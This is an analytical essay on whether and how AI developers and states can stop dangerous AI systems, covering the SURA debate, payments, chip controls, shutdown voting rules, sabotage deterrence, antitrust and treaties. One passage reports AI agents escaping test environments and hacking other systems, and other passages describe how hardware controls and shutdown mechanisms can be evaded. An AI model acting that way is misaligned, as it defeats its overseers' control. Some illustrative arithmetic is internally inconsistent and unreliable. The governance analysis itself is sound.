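A company that stops building more capable systems can assign its researchers to other work. More than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If each of them spends a year on this work, they will contribute more than 100 person-years of research, continuing after the six-week training delay ends. The move could easily matter more than the delay.

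Whether safety work reduces the danger from other developers' systems depends on the kind of work. Better security for Anthropic's model weights benefits everyone because it prevents thieves from becoming new actors with a system to run. A published method for detecting deception in a model helps any company that applies it, but the least cautious actor may not use it.

Stopping may also be a skill that needs practice. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". A company that has never held back a training run does not know which contracts, teams and computers will cause trouble when it tries. Lifland likewise values the 14-day wait partly as practice.

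### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, a public argument about "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", raised these considerations together. Scott Alexander coined the term in a post opposing the idea, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this view, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their worried employees should resign, including those working on safety, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. Alexander objects that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

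#### Alexander's case for staying in the race

Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) understands Plan C to mean that the companies most worried about safety widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, spend the time making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

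Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. If the most careful companies have stopped and lost their best people by the time Plan A fails, less careful companies will build the technology without them. A strategy that slightly improves the odds of a global pause could therefore make a good outcome less likely overall.

The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending well if it does, and that Plan C has a 50% chance of success without a pause. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54%. If stopping alone raises the chance of a pause to 15% but lowers Plan C's chance from 50% to 45%, the overall chance falls to 52%. If Plan C's chance instead falls from 10% to 9%, the overall chance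 rises from 18% to 21%, because stopping takes only one percentage point from Plan C rather than five.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply to Buterin in which Alexander stresses that he wants a mutual pause first and, failing that, a pause among the most worried companies. He objects to the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He writes that war is evil, but that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he thinks no country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

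Pace replies with cases in which the better side is building the same deadly thing. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill all crops and then all people. One country secretly builds up its arsenal to blackmail another, and a third races to build up its own first, planning to disarm the blackmailer afterwards. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the third country. His cases fit AI better than Alexander's if the careful company's system is itself a serious danger to everyone, and less well if it is mainly a defence against the others.

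#### Irving's limited and conditional pauses

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research as well. Instead of closing or dismissing its staff, it moves them to alignment and products, so it still has something to sell. If other companies do not pause in response, it resumes training.

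A conditional pause, which continues only if others stop too, limits what a company can lose by stopping. In the stag hunt at a 20% risk, stopping lowers a company's loss by 1.80 if its rival stops too and raises it by 0.80 if the rival continues. If the rival will continue unless the company's stop changes its mind, stopping for good is worthwhile only if the chance of changing its mind is at least 31%. If the company stops for a trial period that adds only 0.08 to its loss, rather than 0.80, a 4% chance is enough.

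The trial has to be long enough for others to respond, though. A rival that knows training will resume in six weeks can wait, and a government may need months to act. A longer trial requires a greater sacrifice but gives others a real opportunity to join.

Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause than to pause unconditionally. A company that promises to stop if others do must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join.

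That seems right about starting a pause, but Irving's version raises the same difficulty at the end, when the company has to decide whether others have responded. OpenAI had already held back some training in 2026 for its own reasons. A company that had paused could easily have mistaken this for a response, or used the lack of a formal announcement as an excuse to resume.

Anthropic's November delay was limited in Irving's sense, but it did not depend on what rivals did. It covered pretraining rather than all capabilities research. It was to end when the company had met its own standards, so it gave other companies no particular reason to join.

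#### Mowshowitz and Buterin reply

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that a company helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop unless it has a very good reason not to. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for this, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But it does not follow that every person should do both jobs, since some can campaign for a pause while others prepare for its failure.

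Mowshowitz also doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander says. An engineer who resigns and explains why may frighten politicians into action and make the remaining companies more careful. He expects moderate forms of SURA to help both plans, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear and extreme forms could harm Plan C.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more fundamental objection, though he claims only medium confidence in all of it. He argues that Plan C fails a principle from Alexander's own earlier essays, which is to treat others in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Despite the plan's gentle tone, he says, it amounts to arguing that we are the good people and should therefore build the dangerous technology before the bad people do, which a nationalist in any country could also argue.

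The objection has force because people are bad at judging whether they are the careful ones. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, but all five will follow Plan C and speed up. Alexander can reply that some actors really are more careful than others, and that a rule under which only the careful ones stop leaves the reckless ones to continue. Both points can be true, so the outside checks suggested earlier for each company's safety matter here too.

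### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of this dispute would shrink if people agreed on a few facts, such as how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and does not say this depends on an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the leading companies cannot do it without an international deal, however careful they are. If Lifland is right, preserving a lead of a few months is worth much less than Alexander supposes.

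Another factual question is how soon the danger will arrive. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes a stop today look premature. Buterin describes the opposing belief that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. People also disagree about how rivals respond to a stop, which experience could help settle. The case for pausing alone becomes stronger if another company delays a training run in the months after Anthropic's announcement and cites Anthropic's example as a reason, and weaker if rivals advertise that they are still training at full speed.

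Agreement on the facts would not settle whether a company may endanger people who never consented in order to protect them from somebody worse. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to build a machine that might kill everyone will not accept building it because the odds are 80% instead of 60%. Mowshowitz does not believe in absolute moral rules of this kind, but he says that building such a machine does seem to break one. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a stop are mostly about consequences: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

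In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, a company that continues because its rivals would otherwise win has to work much harder for a general stop than an ordinary company would.

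### Questions to answer before deciding

An actor that may face this choice should write down its answers to these questions while it is still calm and before its rivals make an announcement.

1. Does the dangerous system already exist? If it is running, delaying the next model does not help, and the actor must decide whether to switch the present one off.
2. How much would the danger fall if nobody else reacted?
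3. Who would gain the customers, staff and computing power, and have outsiders found them to be less careful?
4. Which rival or government is most likely to follow, and what is it waiting to see? An actor that cannot name one should not count on others joining.
5. How long is the lead, how much of it would the stop use up, and what safety work would the actor do in that time?
6. Could outsiders confirm the stop, and could the actor publish the evidence behind it?
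7. Which events would end the stop, and who would judge whether they had happened?
8. Would the actor still refuse to run the system if it were certain that refusing would change nothing?

An actor that answers yes to the last question has a moral reason to stop, whatever its rivals do. For other actors, stopping for good makes most sense when their own system accounts for a large share of the danger, or when their lead is of little use because making the system safe will take far longer than the lead will last. A conditional pause suits an actor that can name another actor likely to follow and can wait long enough for it to respond. Continuing is easiest to defend when the rivals are demonstrably less careful, no one is likely to follow if the actor stops, and the actor has said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

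## Changing the rule or the actors so that a stop can hold

If any one actor can keep a system running, it runs until the estimated risk passes the highest stopping threshold among the actors. Anyone who wants a shutdown to hold can try to lower that threshold, reduce the number of actors, or change the rule so that one actor can no longer decide for the rest. The remedies in this table don't change the rule.

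| Remedy | Who could use it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Other actors, scientists, governments | Time, and the release of sensitive test results | The actor understands the danger and continues |
| Payment | Governments, or the other actors together | Everything the actor would gain by continuing | New holders appear and ask for money too |
| Help in kind | Companies with safer systems or better security | Useful technology goes to a rival | The actor takes the help and keeps the old system |
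| Binding minimum standard | Governments, in their own territory | Inspections and lost business | The least cautious actor stays outside |
| Limits on releasing weights | Developers and their governments | Less open research, more power for a few companies | One developer publishes, or a thief makes a copy |
| Control of chips or hosting | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Close surveillance of computing | The system runs on a few hidden chips |

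The first four act on the least cautious actor, and the last two reduce the number of actors.

### Persuasion and payment

Persuasion works best on an actor that has made an honest mistake, but it can also change what actors expect of one another. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose restraint nobody matches, small gains for a company that exploits others' restraint, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

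The stag hunt shows how much some of these conditions matter. At a risk of 20%, a company in the earlier example stops if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop. Halving the prize for continuing alone lowers that threshold to 22%. A company that puts the risk at 11% needs to be 90% sure that its rival will stop, but only 44% sure if evidence persuades it that the risk is 20%. Askell and colleagues warn campaigners that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

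An actor that knows the danger and still wants to continue may stop for money. Take the organisation with a threshold of 30% in the opening example, and suppose that it gains 3 by continuing and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 7 (illustrative figures, like the others in this section unless a source is named). If it receives a payment s for stopping, its threshold becomes

(G − s)/(G + L).

A payment of 2 lowers the organisation's threshold from 30% to 10%. At an estimated risk of 12%, it would now stop, and so would the other four. Paying it more would achieve little, because another organisation also has a threshold of 10%.

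Somebody has to raise the money, and each of the others would prefer not to. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, model an agreement that any actor may join or leave. The members choose what is best for them jointly, and each receives what it could get by leaving, plus a share of any surplus. Caparrós and Finus find that agreements among unequal actors fail without payments, but well-designed payments can sustain even an agreement that includes everyone.

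Suppose that a full shutdown costs the fifth actor 15 and is worth 4 to each of the other four, or 16 in total. If each of the four pays 3.8, the fifth receives 15.2 and all five come out 0.2 ahead. If any of the four withdrew, the shutdown would not happen, because the remaining three gain only 12 between them and would not pay 15. Now suppose the shutdown is worth 10 to each of the four. Any two of them could then afford to pay the fifth, so a deal with four payers would not hold, because each would have a reason to let the others pay. A deal with two payers could still hold.

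Payment also attracts new claimants. If each of the four gains 4, together they can afford to buy out one actor that wants 15. But if the weights are public, a second person can download them and ask for the same amount, and the four would have only 1 left.

### Help in kind

Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, asked whether it is better to give a weak link money or in-kind help. On Hirshleifer's island, for example, a rich resident could give a poor neighbour cash or build part of the neighbour's dyke. In Vicary and Sandler's two-country model, cash can leave both countries better off if they are equally good at producing the public good.

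Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested a similar model. Suppose two people have 10 units of wealth between them, the poorer has 1.75 of those units, and each is willing to spend two thirds of their wealth on a dyke. The poorer person builds to a height of 1.17, and the richer one has no reason to go higher. If the richer person gives away 2.25, the poorer one has 4 and builds to 2.67. Given the preferences in the model, the richer person is better off despite giving away more than a quarter of their wealth. Lei and colleagues quote Vicary's earlier remark that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

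Lei and colleagues compared cash with help in kind in an experiment where 140 students in New Zealand played in pairs for 30 rounds, with each pair sharing 10 units. Pairs did better with cash when the split was 6.25 to 3.75 and with help in kind when it was 8.25 to 1.75, although in theory the two should have worked equally well. Richer players who could choose preferred to help in kind, even where cash would have served them better. Pairs generally produced too little of the public good under either scheme.

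Helping a single weak link can be worthwhile for everyone. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that when players do not know one another's costs, making even one player more likely to have lower costs benefits all of them.

An actor can build a neighbour's dyke but cannot switch off a neighbour's copy of an AI system. The nearest equivalent is to give the neighbour a safer system that does the same work. If that system is worth 2 to the organisation with a threshold of 30%, and the organisation can have it only by giving up the dangerous one, the organisation's threshold falls to 10%, just as it would with a payment of 2. A safer system has an advantage over cash because it is worth little to someone who downloaded the weights only to demand money. Help with security is closer to building the neighbour's dyke, because a company that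 is good at protecting weights can install the protection itself and so prevent a theft that would create another actor.

### Minimum standards and their reach

A treaty could set a level of risk above which every member must stop. But countries tend to sign treaties that require little of them. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. Most signatories had already made the cut or were well on the way, and on average they had achieved two thirds of it before the treaty was drafted. The United Kingdom, whose situation was very different, did not sign.

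The five organisations in the opening example, with thresholds of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, would behave the same way. All five could accept a rule to stop at 30%, because it would change nothing. A rule to stop at 10% would change the behaviour of only the fifth organisation, which therefore has the most reason to stay out.

A government can impose a standard without the actor's consent, but only where its law applies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined at most €1.2 billion. If it expected to lose more than that by stopping, it might pay the fine and carry on, so the power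 to restrict market access matters more.

A model barred from the European market can keep running elsewhere. A provider in another country can still serve customers there, and a laboratory outside Europe that has downloaded open weights can keep using them. An order could reach further if the provider chose to withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government told it to cut off foreign users. But that would be the provider's decision, and it would not affect copies outside the provider's control.

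On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale but not against a more dangerous one still in the laboratory.

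### Keeping the number of actors small

Limits on releasing weights work only before the release, and they too depend on the least cautious developer. If any one of five developers with equally dangerous models publishes its weights, everyone can get a copy. If each developer independently has a 5% chance per year of publishing, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 54%. A voluntary limit may therefore delay publication without preventing it. For a closed model with a few known holders, taking the copy away from the least cautious holder helps most.

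Controlling chips could work even after a model's weights are published, since the weights can't run without hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small processor to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and lock it if its owner broke agreed rules. Countries that distrust one another would first have to agree on a design. If they could not, two rival blocs might each supply a processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and keep a register of chip plants, chips and data centres.

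One of the proposed checks is to take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone slips n altered chips into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie calculate that this is 63% for 1,000 altered chips. For eight chips, enough to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, it is only 0.8%. Other checks, such as cameras and resident inspectors at the factories, would improve the odds. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they expect the scheme to govern the most powerful models anyway. That is plausible for training, which needs many chips, but much less plausible for a finished model if one running copy is enough to cause a catastrophe.

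### How many votes should stop a system

All these remedies still leave the decision to the least cautious remaining actor. Suppose instead that five actors share control of one system and vote on whether to stop it. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The group's errors depend on how many votes it takes to stop the system.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous system keeps running | Safe system stops |
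|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can stop it) | 0.03% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 5 (anyone can continue) | 67% | 0.03% |

Suppose five actors judge a system independently, and each is right 80% of the time. If any one of them can keep it running, a dangerous system stops only when all five judge it correctly. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a dangerous system keeps running 67% of the time. A safe system stops only when all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If any one actor can stop the system instead, a dangerous system keeps running 0.03% of the time and a safe one stops 67% of the time. The unilateralist's curse then biases the outcome towards stopping.

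A majority makes the fewest mistakes in total if dangerous and safe systems are equally common, but the two mistakes may not be equally bad. Let R be the number of times worse it is to leave a dangerous system running than to stop a safe one, and let o be the odds, before anyone votes, that the system is dangerous. A vote from someone who is right 80% of the time multiplies or divides these odds by 4. If j of the five actors vote to stop, the group should stop the system when

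o × R × 4^(2j − 5) > 1.

At even odds (o = 1), a majority vote is the best rule as long as R is below 4. If R is between 4 and 64, two votes should be enough to stop the system, and between 64 and 1,024, one should be enough. Above 1,024, the group should stop the system even if all five vote to continue, because five votes from people who are each wrong a fifth of the time are too weak as evidence.

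The initial odds matter as much as R does. If only one system in ten is dangerous, o is 1/9 and each of these limits is nine times as high. An error ratio of 100 would justify letting one actor stop the system when the odds are even, but would require two votes when they are 1/9. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can therefore still disagree about the voting rule because they disagree about the odds.

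The calculation also assumes that the actors vote honestly and, as in the jury theorem, make independent mistakes.

### A stop button for every member

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested a way to put the anyone-can-stop rule into practice. They considered a powerful system governed by a committee of different groups, one of which might accept a risk to the whole world for a political aim that the others do not share. To restrain such a group, they suggested designing systems that are easy to shut down safely and letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown.

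They did not recommend this for every system, and wrote that shutting some down should perhaps need the consent of everyone overseeing them. They also described a trade between two invented organisations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute, in which each gives the other some control over its use of a technology. This could make a stop hold between two rivals, which a committee inside one company cannot do. The simplest technical version of shared control is a computer that runs a program only after several people have entered their passwords.

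Critch and Krueger worried that members might stop the system so often that it became useless. If each of five members has a 2% chance per month of wrongly stopping a safe system, the chance of at least one wrongful stop reaches 70% within a year. The owners might then leave the committee and build a system of their own, which would bring back the original problem.

They also saw that if hospitals and power grids depend on a system, a member could use the button for blackmail by threatening to switch the system off. They proposed giving the power to switch a system off only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and making it possible to take that power away. They saw the threat of blackmail as a reason not to build systems whose sudden loss would harm many people.

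A time limit on stops would reduce the harm from unnecessary ones. For example, any member could stop the system for two weeks, after which it would restart unless a majority voted to keep it off. In the five-actor example, a safe system would still go off for two weeks 67% of the time, but would stay off only 5.8% of the time. If members used the two weeks to run more tests and raised their accuracy to 90%, the final vote would keep a safe system off only 0.9% of the time, and would restart a dangerous one equally rarely. This rule suits a system that people can do without for two weeks, but would work poorly for one that runs a hospital.

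There is little sign that any leading developer has given each member of an outside committee such a button. The idea has survived mainly in proposals for governments. In the scheme by Aarne and Petrie, AI chips would follow a set of rules that expires after, say, three months, and major states or groups of states would have to sign each new version. If the old rules can continue without a new agreement, each state can block a stricter rule, so the most risk-tolerant state in effect decides. If the chips instead lock when the old rules expire, each state can stop everyone by refusing to sign.

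Aarne and Petrie consider the second design because it would allow AI development only with the consent of all the major parties. But a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's chips. Their basic version therefore lets some fraction of states, such as a majority, extend the old rules. They suggest that a veto might be easier to accept if it covered only chips for AI research, while chips that run existing services fell back on a fixed set of basic rules. That would protect hospitals and power grids, but it would not stop a dangerous model already in service.

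### Weitzman's vote for free drivers

Votes in the five-actor example are judgements about a fact. People may also agree on the facts and want different things, as the teams in the Bologna geoengineering experiment did. Weitzman (2015) designed a voting rule for this case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*.

In his model each person has a preferred level of geoengineering. Every unit above that level costs the person λ (lambda), and every unit below it costs 1 − λ. To find the best level, consider a small increase. Let F be the share of people who already have as much as they want. The increase costs each of them λ and gives each of the others 1 − λ, so it does more good than harm only if

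(1 − λ)(1 − F) > λF,

which simplifies to F < 1 − λ. The level should therefore rise until a share 1 − λ of the people want no more. Weitzman proves that a vote will settle on this level if an increase needs the approval of a share λ of the voters and a decrease needs only 1 − λ.

He proposes, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, to count too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little. That makes λ equal to 3/4, so raising the level would take three quarters of the votes and lowering it would take one quarter. In the Bologna experiment, two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. His rule would hold the total at 2 instead of nearly 10, because only four of the six teams, or 67%, would vote to go higher.

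For a yes-or-no choice, the same reasoning lets a system run only if at least R/(R + 1) of the voters want it to, where R is now the harm to each opponent divided by the benefit to each supporter. With five voters and R = 3, the system needs four votes to continue. Three were enough at R = 3 with even odds when the votes were evidence about a fact. More are needed here because the opponents' losses count however few opponents there are, whereas a minority can be mistaken about a fact. A committee should therefore decide whether its members are there to judge the danger or to represent those exposed to it.

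Weitzman's rule is attractive partly because nobody has to divide up the costs or pay anybody else. But it depends on strong assumptions, in particular that λ is the same for everyone. Weitzman suggests a world assembly with votes in proportion to population. China and India, with about a third of the world's people between them, could then block any increase or force a decrease. He concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive and that there are very few precedents for binding international votes.

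A country that loses the vote also still has its aircraft, just as an AI company that loses one still has its copy of the system. Weitzman adds an executive body to punish countries that disobey, and without it the vote would be only advisory.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also enforce a stop by threatening one another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say major powers may soon be in such a standoff, because AI projects are vulnerable to attacks that states can already carry out. A state has less reason to start a project that threatens its rivals if it expects them to sabotage the project. The paper stresses that it is describing deterrence and suggesting how to make it stable, not calling for attacks.

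Barnett and Scher, discussing the idea, describe escalating steps from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. They argue that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the others are doing and can sabotage it, and that states could deliberately improve both abilities.

A small calculation shows why a state needs both. Suppose a project costs 2 and brings a prize of 10 if nobody interferes. A rival notices it with probability v and, having noticed it, wrecks it with probability s. The project is not worth starting if

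(1 − vs) × 10 < 2,

which means that vs must be above 80%. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project and a 90% chance of wrecking it, the product is 81% and deterrence just works. If either figure falls to 80%, the product is 72% and the project goes ahead. (A threat of further punishment would make deterrence easier.)

Deterrence of this kind lets any capable state stop a project, so one state's mistake can stop a safe one. If five states each had an independent 20% chance of misjudging a safe project as dangerous, and attacked whenever they did, there would be a 67% chance of an attack. A mistaken attack would also do far more harm than a committee's mistaken decision to stop, because the other side might retaliate.

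Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the threat deters only governments that already believe in it, and there is always a danger that one of them has not heard of it. They expect such a regime to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They also worry that each side, to stay competitive, would want AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power. They grant that a race would also increase the danger of escalation, so this danger alone is not enough to choose between a race and such a regime.

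In a later paper with the political scientist Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), they question whether states would carry out the threat. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might do more, but the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and they find it hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. They allow for an exception if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, pointing out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic setback.

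If they are right, the threat is least believable early on, when a stop would be easiest, and becomes believable only when there is little time left. It also works only against large projects that a rival can find, so it cannot deter thousands of unknown people who have downloaded a model.

### Whether companies may agree to stop

Companies could avoid much of this danger by agreeing among themselves to stop, but competition law makes such an agreement difficult. When rivals agree to produce less, customers usually pay more, so courts and regulators are suspicious of these agreements. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that it might be hard for companies to share control of AI within the letter and spirit of antitrust law.

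On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

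The case for a waiver is that the legal risk falls on companies that stop together. In the stag hunt at a 20% risk, suppose that lawsuits would lower each company's expected payoff by 0.5 if both stopped, and by nothing otherwise. Each company would then need to be 62% confident that the other would stop, up from 44%, before it did better by stopping too. If lawsuits lowered the expected payoff by more than 1, each company would do better to continue even if it was certain that the other would stop.

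The argument against an antitrust exemption is that companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and newcomers out, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to share test results. But a joint promise to withdraw profitable products is closer to what antitrust law forbids, so companies would probably want firmer protection before making one.

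A government order avoids most of the difficulty, because companies that are legally required to stop need no agreement with their rivals. A company can also stop alone, or announce a conditional pause, without signing anything. But the lawsuit is about public statements, so until the court rules, a company's lawyers may advise against even saying that it would stop if others did.

### What an international agreement would have to verify

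An order or agreement within one country doesn't cover actors in other countries, so a stop may need a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, because large collections of chips are fairly easy to find and count. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Governments would have to keep lowering any limit, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation.

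Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which auditors would examine models above the limit, along with the security and management of the companies that make them. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The institutes would sometimes pause safe models and sometimes fail to pause dangerous ones. The British institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The treaty would therefore have to specify how many institutes must agree before a pause begins, and the table of voting rules applies to institutes as well as companies.

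A limit on training can prevent the next dangerous model, but it does not shut down one that already exists. To shut one down, the parties would first have to define the system, including altered copies and rival models with the same abilities. They could not confirm that everyone had deleted the weights, because a 1.4-terabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was running the model, which means knowing where the suitable chips are and what they are being used for.

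The owners of those chips will want to keep some of their work secret. Aarne and Petrie propose processors that are meant to show whether a chip has been used within the rules, so that inspectors need not read everything on it. Chips made before the scheme would lack these processors, so governments would have to register the large existing stocks and monitor them in other ways. Someone would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to do this and report their findings to an international body, much as they now do with nuclear weapons.
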